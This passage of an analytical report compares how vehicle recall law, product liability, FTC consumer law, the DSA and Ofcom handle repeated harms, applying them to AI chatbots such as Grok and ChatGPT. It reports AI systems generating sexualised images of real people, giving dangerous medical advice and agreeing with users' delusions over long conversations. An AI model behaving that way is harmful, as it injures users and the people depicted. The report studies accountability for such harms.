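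The number of failures can be small relative to the number of products sold. *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, explains that "significant" means more than a minimal number and need not be a substantial percentage. In the wheel case, the government had sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures. GM had fitted 810,000 of the wheels, so the reported failures amounted to about one in 1,900. A statistician estimated that contacting every known complainant would have produced evidence of 1,503 failures, or about one in 540. The D.C. Circuit considered this evidence clearly sufficient to show a significant number of failures.

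The court excluded failures caused by age and expected wear. Brake linings and light bulbs wear out, and nobody could afford a car whose parts never did. But owners expected these wheels to last as long as the truck, and some failed at low mileage, so wear could not explain the failures.

The court called owner abuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen "ordinary abuse" and counted it as part of normal operation. Overloading was foreseeable, since GM's own lawyer had said "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". Unforeseeable or "gross" abuse is a defence for the manufacturer. The court's example was a wheel that collapses under four times its specified load, if that is also about twice the load anyone could realistically expect.

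This test is practical for a regulator because the government doesn't have to find the engineering cause or show how each owner used the truck. Once it proves a significant number of failures and rules out age and wear, the court presumes that they happened in normal operation. The manufacturer then has to produce evidence of gross abuse. GM had some, because a few of the owners' statements described heavily loaded trucks, so the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for trial. The court also pointed out that GM's defence was weakened by a plate on each truck that gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700.

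GM also argued that it had already warned owners. In 1969 it sent letters about the dangers of overloading and offered free replacement wheels to owners who had added campers. The court found that the letters were no defence, because in them GM blamed certain kinds of use and never acknowledged a defect in the wheel. X's first statement on Grok had a similar shortcoming, because X warned users against making illegal content without acknowledging that Grok easily produced it.

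The vehicle safety statute does not cover chatbots, but its distinctions would help an assessor judge repeated misuse. Asking Grok in plain words to undress someone resembles overloading a truck, since any developer should expect some users to try it. Working through dozens of prompts to defeat a safeguard is closer to gross abuse, at least until the method becomes widely known. The exception for wear would be of little use to a developer, because software doesn't wear out.

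The low numerical threshold is harder to apply to AI, because almost any error in a very popular chatbot would exceed it. The vehicle statute avoids this problem by covering only unreasonable risks of accidents, a phrase Congress chose to allow a common-sense balance between safety and cost. Nobody disputed that a collapsing wheel could kill. An equivalent rule for AI would also need to limit the kinds of harm it covers.

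### Waymo's school bus recall

A recall by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, shows how the American regulator responds when failures continue after a fix. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, so that children can cross the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows that the agency began with a report of one car that had failed to remain stopped, then set out to find similar incidents and determine the extent of the problem.

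On 24 November, the NHTSA official Topka wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils travel to and from school. Topka asked whether Waymo would do so and whether it had fixed the software. Waymo had already assured the district that it had issued a fix, but the district listed at least five later violations, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of these may have happened before Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November.

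Waymo announced a voluntary recall on 5 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described the defect as cars stopping, or beginning to stop, for a bus and then moving off too soon. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) says the recall took 3,067 robotaxis off the road, but Waymo had updated every affected car before filing the NHTSA report, so the recall formally recorded a patch already in place.

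The incidents continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article on a little-known blog that quotes the agency's filing, adds that the total is not public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the cars always stopped, because a police officer or camera has to catch a car before it can be cited.

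The update may also have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before the update and 30 in the nine school months after it. Then 60 per cent of the incidents would have come after the update, although the monthly rate had halved. Changes in the number of cars and in how closely schools watched them would also complicate the comparison.

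Under the General Motors test, a lower failure rate would not excuse Waymo if the remaining failures were still significant in number and created an unreasonable risk. Waymo also could not easily blame careless owners, because it owns the cars and its software drives them. The cause of the later incidents still matters for the remedy. If the cars kept moving off too soon, the patch failed, but if they never recognised the bus, Waymo may have fixed the defect it described and left another that looks the same to a bystander.

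### Design defects, misuse and warnings

NHTSA can demand a recall before anyone is hurt, whereas a product liability claim usually begins with an injury. The D.C. Circuit stressed this difference when it refused to apply the ordinary rules on fault and damages to a preventive statute. A recall doesn't by itself prove an injured person's claim.

Product liability is mostly state law, so the details vary. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, defines a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Some states add or substitute a test of whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

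Musk's comparison of Grok to a pen fails legally on the question of whether a safer alternative exists. Nobody can make a useful pen that is unable to write a threat, but rival chatbots refused the prompts that Reuters reporters gave to Grok, which is good evidence of a safer alternative. xAI could reply that its rivals also refuse harmless requests, and a court would have to weigh that loss of usefulness against the harm avoided.

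A design claim can succeed even if the user misused the product. Manufacturers have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to misuse a product, as GM had to consider overloading. If the misuse was bizarre or took great effort, a court may find that the design was not defective or that the user's conduct caused the injury.

A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk. A clear notice that a chatbot makes mistakes about drug doses might lead a user to check with a pharmacist. A warning is nearly useless for Grok's images, because the person who reads it is not the person in the photograph. Under the Restatement, a warning is also no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

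A single injured person can win a product liability claim, whereas the General Motors test requires a significant number of failures. Earlier incidents help to show that the company knew of the danger or could have foreseen it, but American courts generally admit them for this purpose only if they are substantially similar to the claimant's case. A lawyer who collects fifty complaints about a chatbot's medical advice, political bias and rudeness may be able to use only the three that resemble the client's case. The editors of the AI Incident Database use almost the same standard to decide whether one incident is a variant of another.

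Developers can also dispute that a chatbot's words are a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed over defects in the Character.AI app, but not over the ideas and expressions within it. This distinction is workable for a missing age check or parental alert. It is much harder to apply to a model's tendency to agree with its user, because that tendency is part of both the design and what the model says.

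The other difficulty is causation, because a claimant has to show that the defect contributed to a particular injury. OpenAI's estimate of how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT doesn't establish this for any individual. That person's conversations with ChatGPT are likely to be far better evidence.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

Consumer law focuses on the company's conduct. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and it isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long said that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Repeated cases can therefore establish an unfair practice even when no single victim lost enough to justify a lawsuit.

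A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that affects their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Incidents can show that a statement was false. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children while its own records show harmful conversations with children every week, the records contradict the advertisement, whatever caused the conversations. Many state consumer laws are similar.

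Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The complaints describe ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. By presenting these cases together, the states suggest that the fault lies in how OpenAI built ChatGPT rather than in isolated conversations.

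The states can prove that a broad promise of safety was misleading without showing that the failures share a cause, because several unrelated faults would contradict the promise just as well. They need more evidence to prove that the design itself is at fault, because a model might give bad medical advice when it lacks the relevant knowledge but encourage a delusion because it tends to agree with people. Evidence that one feature of ChatGPT's training contributed to both failures, or that OpenAI knew of the pattern and had a feasible remedy, would greatly strengthen the case.

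OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Better protections are relevant to what a court should order now, but they don't show whether earlier statements were accurate when OpenAI made them. Protections for children also don't answer the allegations about adults. OpenAI could defend itself better by showing that its safety claims were specific and properly qualified, or that ChatGPT handles the great majority of these conversations well. Neither side has yet had to prove its account at trial.

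The FTC is at an earlier stage. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, as part of an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

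A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it doesn't show that either company broke the law. But the choice of documents suggests that the FTC might build a case by comparing a company's internal list of incidents with its public statements about safety, and the dates of those incidents with the dates of its safeguards.

### What each law needs proved

| Law | Number of cases | Cause | Knowledge | Inadequate process |
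|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | No minimum, though scale influences how Ofcom responds | No need to trace each post to a fault | Triggers the duty to take content down, but not the duty to assess risks | The central question |
| US vehicle safety law | A significant number, which can be a tiny share of products | No engineering cause needed, but age, wear and gross abuse don't count | Not needed to establish a defect | Not needed |
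| Product liability | One injury | The defect must have contributed to that injury | A foreseeable risk is usually enough | Not needed for a design claim, but can support a claim of negligence |
| Unfair practice (FTC Act) | Enough for substantial injury, which can be slight harm to many people | The practice must cause the injury or be likely to | Not needed | Can itself be the unfair practice |
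| Deceptive practice (FTC Act) | No minimum | No technical cause needed, but the claim must be likely to mislead | Not needed | Not needed |

Suppose 300 people ask a chatbot ordinary questions about side effects and report that it told them to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Under a rule like the General Motors test, 300 reports could be enough to presume a defect even if the chatbot had 100 million users, because the possible harm is grave and the use was normal. A patient who became ill could use similar earlier reports to show that the developer should have foreseen the danger, but would still have to prove that the advice contributed to the illness. If the developer had advertised reliable health advice, the FTC could bring a deception case without finding anyone who became ill. Ofcom might have no case, because bad medical advice is not usually illegal content and the chatbot gave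 it in private.

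## Comparing with failures of social media platforms

Every large social network, even a well-run one, carries some scams and illegal posts. Regulators therefore began working out when bad content means that a platform's systems are failing well before chatbots raised the same problem. In late 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings under the DSA against TikTok and against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Both companies can still read the Commission's file and respond, and the Commission could drop or narrow either case. Earlier that year, a New Mexico jury found against Meta after seeing the company's internal documents.

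### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. In an investigation that began in April 2024, it found that millions of these advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU, or very roughly a thousand times each. Meta itself caused these displays, because an advertisement reaches people only when Meta's system shows it to them.

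The Commission alleges that Meta did not sufficiently assess tactics that scammers used repeatedly. In one, scammers used AI-generated or altered material to impersonate a public figure and suggest that this person had profited from an investment. People who clicked typically landed on a fraudulent page that might ask for their payment details. According to the Commission, Meta also failed to take or adapt measures to detect the fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting the ones they recognised.

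Meta identified the risk of scams in its annual reports under the DSA, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the first four reports. The Commission takes this as a sign that Meta failed to learn from experience.

Another possible explanation is that Meta's checks improved every year, but the risk stayed the same because scammers, who make money by getting past those checks, improved too. An investigator could find out which happened by following one tactic at a time. Meta was learning if scammers had to replace fake celebrity endorsements with something else, but not if much the same endorsements got through four years running. The Commission's complaint about repeated tactics suggests that the endorsements kept working, but the Commission would need figures for each tactic to prove this.

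Meta "firmly" rejects the findings. It said it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams and 159 million advertisements in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). It also said it works with police, verifies advertisers and uses AI tools to detect impersonation of celebrities.

Meta's figures and the Commission's could both be right. If Meta had removed 159 million scam advertisements and missed 5 million, it would have caught about 97 per cent of them. But a count of removals doesn't show how many people saw each advertisement before it came down. The count also rises when scammers submit more advertisements, even if Meta gets no better at catching them. Meta would have a stronger defence if it could show that scam advertisements now get fewer impressions before removal than they did four years ago.

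The Commission suggests that Meta should know who is behind each advertisement, let users easily report large numbers of suspected scams, train its reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks. These are changes to how Meta runs its advertising business, and removing individual advertisements would not achieve them. Since Meta says it already verifies advertisers, the dispute over verification will probably be about how many it verifies and how thoroughly.

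The consumer organisation BEUC had given the Commission evidence about scams on Meta's platforms, according to its *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026). BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, told the Associated Press that scams were a "systemic issue concerning several large online platforms". If other platforms have just as many scams, Meta may not be unusually careless, but that wouldn't excuse it under the DSA, because each platform has to assess and reduce its own risks.

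### Harmful repetition on TikTok

A scam advertisement is harmful by itself, whereas the TikTok case concerns videos that are lawful, comply with TikTok's rules and may do no harm to someone who sees only one.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, describes how the feed recommends more of one type of video the more a user interacts with it. This is harmless for cooking videos, but the Commission believes that endless videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage people's mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

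Investigators studied about 20,000 TikTok videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). They deliberately left out videos that were illegal or broke TikTok's rules. Officials gave the "what I eat in a day" trend as an example of content that looks harmless in isolation but becomes damaging through repetition.

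Studying sequences of videos makes it easier to tell whether repetition comes from chance or from a platform's design. If 2 per cent of a platform's videos were about extreme dieting and the feed chose at random, the chance of a given five in a row all being about dieting would be roughly 1 in 300 million. If such runs are common, the feed is producing them. But this doesn't prove that the repetition does harm, because people who are already unhappy may seek out sad videos and watch them for longer.

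To separate the two, researchers could compare users who have a safeguard against repetition with similar users who don't. TikTok apparently had a group without one. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that TikTok had withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10 per cent of its users. One of them was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't show that the changes would have saved him. But a company that runs such an experiment can learn how much its safeguard helps, and once it knows the safeguard works, it has little excuse for withholding it.

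TikTok had already acknowledged in its 2025 risk report that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm people's well-being, even when every video complies with its rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds two weaknesses in how TikTok assessed this risk.

TikTok rated rabbit holes as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and spending too long on the app. It rated the category's severity medium-high, its probability likely, and the risk remaining after safeguards medium. These ratings don't show how serious TikTok thought rabbit holes were on their own.

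TikTok also supported the medium rating with figures on the videos it had removed for breaking its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against rabbit holes, called dispersion, is meant to break up runs of similar videos that those policies allow. The removal figures therefore don't show whether users still get many permitted videos on the same theme. Isola adds that TikTok doesn't specify how much repetition it tolerates and measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by whether they work.

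The Commission says TikTok's safeguards don't work well enough because dispersion doesn't reduce repetition enough, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over users' choice to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

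TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience", according to The Express Tribune's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). Investigators could test the claim about control by playing the same videos for the same length of time on two new accounts and pressing "not interested" on only one. If the two feeds looked the same a week later, the button would not be giving users much control.

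An official told reporters that the investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is encouraging for anyone assessing AI systems, since even full access to a large model may not explain why it behaves as it does. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. That is sensible, but outsiders can't judge how good the tests were, and TikTok will have to rely on the case file to challenge them.

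The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. It has also proposed a bill, the KIDS Act, with a general rule against relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired the proposal. When several companies share a harmful design, a common rule may work better than a series of long cases.

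### What Meta's internal documents changed

The Commission's cases mostly concern what Meta and TikTok should have assessed, whereas New Mexico's case against Meta concerned what the company already knew.

The case grew out of a 2023 undercover operation in which state investigators set up accounts posing as users under 14. According to Newser, the accounts quickly received explicit material, and adults seeking sexual content contacted them. A few test accounts can prove that this happens, but not how often it happens to real children or whether Meta knew. Without further evidence, Meta could plausibly describe the adults as criminals who had evaded its safeguards.

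Jurors then saw many of Meta's internal messages and reports on child safety, and heard from executives, engineers and whistleblowers who had left the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they also considered whether specific statements about safety by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had misled users. On 24 March 2026 they found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, said that executives had known of the harm and ignored warnings, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026).

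Some of what Meta knew had been public since 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. In a 2019 slide, the company's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The slide is good evidence that the company knew of a possible problem by 2019, but it doesn't reliably measure how common the harm was among all teenage girls.

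Internal documents matter because they can rule out the possibility that a company failed to notice a pattern, perhaps through carelessness. If the company noticed and kept reassuring parents, it made a decision that affected every child on the platform. The jury didn't have to decide whether Instagram's design had injured any particular child, because New Mexico had sued under a consumer protection law.

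The jury awarded the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026). That works out to 75,000 violations. The state had sought about $2.1 billion.

In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and change its platforms. Newsday's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) lists changes including less addictive features, better age checks, better handling of reports of child sexual abuse and limits on how chatbots interact with children. The judge had found Meta to be a public nuisance, according to Open Magazine's *A US Judge Just Called Meta a 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim about a condition that harms the public at large. It suits repeated harm because a court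 can order a company to correct the whole condition without first tracing each injury.

Meta said that it would appeal and that it had been "transparent about the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors". In that reply, Meta blames the harm on the users who committed the abuse. That may be fair for the abuse itself, but it doesn't address the jury's finding that Meta concealed what it knew.

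The size of a penalty is a poor guide to how widespread a harm was. In a separate New Mexico case, over privacy, hate speech and misinformation, a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The resulting penalty, reported in PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026), was far larger than the one for 75,000 violations.

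Regulators may not always get such documents. Meta also agreed to pay $17.1 billion to settle claims by 29 states that it had hidden social media's harms to young people. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge who approved the deal raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, which keeps many communications with lawyers out of court. The settlement doesn't prove what Meta knew, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

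Verdicts like New Mexico's may make companies more reluctant to record what goes wrong. The DSA partly counters this, because a very large platform can be in breach just for never studying a serious risk.

### Evidence that the system is at fault

These cases relied on four kinds of evidence. Each has an equivalent for AI systems, and each can mislead.

| Evidence | Platform example | Equivalent for an AI system | How it can mislead |
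|---|---|---|---|
| The harm persists across reports | The risk of scams stayed largely unchanged over four annual reports | Successive versions of a model fail the same test | Abusers may have improved as fast as the safeguards |
| The company knew | Meta's correspondence on child safety | Test results and staff warnings from before the launch | A company that looks for problems will have more of these documents than one that doesn't |
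| The design amplifies the harm | TikTok's feed repeats whatever a user lingers on | A chatbot that developers trained to please people agrees with a user's delusion | People already at risk may use the feature more |
| Tools fail the people who complain | TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while | A victim reports a picture, and the next user can make it again | A tool may work for most people and fail only those who write to the regulator |

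An assessor should look for more than one kind of evidence. A problem may persist simply because it is hard to fix. But if staff described a workable remedy two years ago and the company never tried it, difficulty no longer explains the delay.

### How far the comparison holds

People outside the companies made the scam advertisements on Meta's platforms and the dieting videos on TikTok. Such content can be an isolated case that the platform failed to catch. A chatbot's harmful reply, however rare, comes from the developer's own model, and the developer can check it before anyone sees it. This makes it easier to trace AI incidents to a fault in the system and to hold the company responsible.

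Two differences count in the developer's favour. Platforms can block copies of known illegal images by comparing uploads with a database, but a newly generated image has no match, so the developer's filter has to classify it by its content. The user of a generator may also have requested the harmful result, for example by telling Grok to undress a neighbour, whereas a platform can show someone many more sad videos just because they lingered on one.

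Meta sells and displays advertisements, and TikTok chooses the next video, so regulators could concentrate on the companies' own conduct. But a federal law from the 1990s still protects American platforms from liability for what users post, and Torrez wants lawmakers to reconsider it. Meta has also compared Instagram's design to a newspaper's decisions about its front page. Law360's *Meta's Newspaper Analogy Doesn't Sway Instagram Judge* reports that a Massachusetts judge challenged the comparison. An AI developer would find it harder to use a law about users' posts to defend what its own model wrote, but it could still argue that the output is protected speech.

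A standalone chatbot has no feed, so a harmful reply normally reaches one person unless that person shares it. A single failure therefore spreads much less than a viral post, and on this point the comparison with social media overstates the danger of chatbots. Grok's public account was different because it published its pictures on X.

The TikTok case applies to long chatbot conversations. A chatbot could reinforce a delusion over a hundred messages, each of which would pass a content filter, so the log of harmful outputs would be empty. A developer that cited the number of requests it had blocked would be repeating TikTok's mistake of citing removals. Assessors need to test whole conversations, including some in which the user asks the chatbot to drop a subject, and check whether it returns to that subject twenty messages later.

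Updates make it harder to interpret a harm that persists. A developer may replace a chatbot's underlying model several times between two annual reports, and can then fairly object that last year's failures belong to a product it has withdrawn. But if the same harm continues through three replacements, it probably comes from something the versions share, such as their training data or the company's testing. That would be stronger evidence of a systematic fault than the same harm continuing in an unchanged product.

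A developer that runs its own model can change it for all users within hours. Meta can update its checks just as fast, but it can't change how scammers behave. An AI developer therefore has less excuse than Meta for delay when a fix is available.

Central control can also make an isolated defect look like a failing system. Thousands of bad posts from unconnected people on a platform would usually suggest weak moderation, but thousands of bad replies from a chatbot may all come from one faulty update, like xAI's in July 2025. An assessor should therefore first check whether the incidents came from a single version.

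A developer loses this control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. People can download the weights and run their own copies, which the developer can't update or switch off. Meta's scam advertisements and TikTok's feed don't raise this problem, because both companies can still change their services. Testing before release matters much more for a model with published weights, because a later patch will reach only those who choose to install it.

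Regulators may not need to compare ChatGPT with social media platforms much longer. Bot Mutiny also reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. That designation would require OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, as Meta and TikTok must, although OpenAI could dispute how much of ChatGPT counts as a search engine. It took four annual reports to establish that Meta's scam risk had hardly changed, so a similar record for ChatGPT would take until about 2030.

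## Choosing a response after the developer has acted

By the time a regulator has enough evidence to act on repeated misuse, the developer has often patched the reported cases. A good patch protects people from then on, but it doesn't settle whether the company had already broken the law. When X announced restrictions on Grok in January 2026, Ofcom welcomed them but kept its investigation open to "get answers into what went wrong and what's being done to fix it", LBC reported.

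| Response | Best reason for choosing it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Close the case | The fault was narrow, retests find nothing, and staff can move to something more serious | Nobody notices if the fault returns |
| Narrow the case | The regulator can finish sooner on the duties that matter most | Breaches of the other duties may never come to light |
| Accept monitored commitments | Users get improvements without waiting for a ruling | The company meets targets that don't measure the harm |
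| Penalise the past breach | A patch doesn't undo the harm, and other companies see that prevention is cheaper | The case takes years and gives companies a reason to reveal less |
| Order a redesign | The cause lies in the design, so each patch misses the next variant | The regulator picks a worse design than the engineers would have |
| Restrict or block the service | Serious harm is continuing and the company hasn't stopped it | Lawful users lose the service while determined abusers get round the block |
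| Ban the function | It does great harm and has little legitimate use in anyone's product | The definition catches harmless tools or misses harmful ones |

A regulator can combine these responses, for example by restricting a feature for a few weeks while it investigates the past breach.

A redesign order makes most sense when retests keep finding new variants of the harm. Regulators rarely know enough to specify the new design, and a filter they describe in detail may be out of date within months. They could instead set a target, such as a maximum failure rate on a secret set of test requests, and let the company choose how to meet it. The company also needs enough staff to do the work. Vergnolle cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that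 year. If those figures are right, an order to add one more filter would not fix the shortage of safety staff.

### Ofcom's decision to narrow its case

Ofcom's investigation of X originally covered duties on illegal content and duties to protect children. Ofcom then found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could sometimes get past X's age gate and open pornography. X changed the system immediately after Ofcom raised the problem. On 14 October 2026 Ofcom stopped pursuing the children's duties, which are to assess risks to children, protect them from harmful content, and handle reports and complaints about such content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026).

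Ofcom made no findings on whether X had met these duties, and said it might return to them if new information emerged. It kept the duties on illegal content in scope, including those on reports and complaints. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke them, it will issue a provisional notice setting out its evidence, and X can respond before the final decision. Ofcom promised another update later in the year, but had not added one to its case page by 2 December.

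Ofcom said it made the decision because X had dealt with its concerns about the age gate and a narrower case would move faster. Its description of the fault also fits an isolated defect, since it said the problem arose only "under specific conditions" and was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation.

A repair to the age gate is also much easier to check than a repair to the safeguard against illegal images. The gate should block every unverified account, so a tester can return to the same pages under the same conditions and see whether it does. The image safeguard is harder to test because users can keep inventing new requests. Repairing the gate stops more children from seeing the material, but the pictures Grok has already made of real people can circulate for years.

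These differences justify treating X's age gate more leniently than its safeguards against illegal images, but not dropping the inquiry into its children's risk assessment. X had to assess the risks to children before making a significant change to its service, and repairing the age gate later doesn't show that it did so before adding Grok's picture editor. Ofcom is still investigating whether X assessed the risks of illegal content before the change. That assessment already covers sexualised images of children, the gravest of these risks, so a second inquiry might add months of work for little extra protection. But without one, the public may never learn whether X considered that Grok could show pornography to children, which was one of the concerns that led to the investigation.

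Outsiders also can't judge how narrow the fault was, because Ofcom's case summary doesn't specify the conditions under which it occurred, how many accounts it affected or how long it lasted. It might have reached very few children if it appeared only with an unusual combination of settings, but if a simple trick was enough, any child who heard of it could have used it. Ofcom could publish these details now that X has fixed the fault. It will at least keep monitoring X's age checks, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

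A quick repair doesn't always end an investigation. In September 2026, a pornography provider introduced age checks, but Ofcom (2026) still fined it £700,000 for not having them earlier, plus £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding information request. The two decisions are consistent if Ofcom distinguishes between a company that had no safeguard and one whose safeguard failed in particular circumstances. By that standard, X's lack of effective controls on Grok in early January looks closer to the pornography provider's case.

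Ofcom has narrowed an investigation before. Hersey (2025) reports that in February 2025 it dropped two of the three parts of its case against OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content. Ofcom stopped examining whether the site kept minors away from restricted material and whether the company had cooperated fully. It continued to examine the company's answers to formal requests for information, so the narrowed case could still end in a penalty.

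### X's commitments on hate and terror content

In December 2025 Ofcom began checking how the largest social media companies handle reports of illegal hate and terror content. Campaigners sent it evidence about X the following March. According to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026), X had removed only 3.3 per cent of the posts and accounts in that evidence that belonged to designated terrorist organisations and known terrorists, and had moderated 4 per cent of the posts encouraging extreme violence. The campaigners chose what to report, so these figures don't show how X handles reports in general, but they are low enough to suggest a systemic problem.

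X then made public commitments about how it handles this content in the UK, which Ofcom (2026) accepted on 15 May:

- X will review reported posts within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours, with both figures calculated over three months.
- It will work with outside experts on its reporting systems, after some organisations said they couldn't tell whether X was acting on their reports.
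- If an account reported for illegal terrorist content turns out to belong to an organisation banned in the UK as terrorist, X will block access to the account there.

X also agreed to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. The commitments are separate from the Grok investigation (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*).

X promised to review and assess at least 85 per cent of reported posts within 48 hours. Good Law Project wrongly describes the deal as forcing X to remove them in that time. A company that looked at every report within an hour and wrongly left 96 per cent of illegal posts online would meet both speed targets. X could also meet them by reviewing 85 per cent of reports in two hours and the other 15 per cent in six days, since the average would be about 23 hours.

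X's first quarterly report, which Ofcom discussed in October, showed that it had met the speed targets. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* reports that review times seemed to have improved since the start of the year, and that Ofcom would check X's data with its own tests. But Ofcom doubted how effectively X removed illegal material, and the same content appeared to be coming back. Feedback on X's work with outside experts was mixed.

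The commitments therefore produced faster reviews within five months, while the Grok investigation had produced no findings after nine. People who report threats benefit from getting an answer sooner. But a target for speed alone doesn't reward X for making better decisions. Ofcom could add targets for the share of illegal posts that X removes and the share that reappear within a month. Its own staff would need to judge a sample of reports, because X could otherwise improve its score by deciding that fewer posts were illegal.

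Monitoring also depends on access to the company's data. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for information about their content moderation, but a court ruled that they had not shown the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

Similar commitments could work for Grok if they covered the harm itself. X could agree to a maximum rate at which its products comply with abusive requests, and Ofcom could measure that rate each quarter using requests X hadn't seen. Such an agreement would protect people while the investigation continued, but it shouldn't replace a decision on whether X assessed the risks before launch.

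### Blocking the service

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok over the images and later restored access. Malaysia and Indonesia restored it after the authorities said that additional safeguards were in place, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s X under EU Commission scrutiny over Grok sexualised images*.

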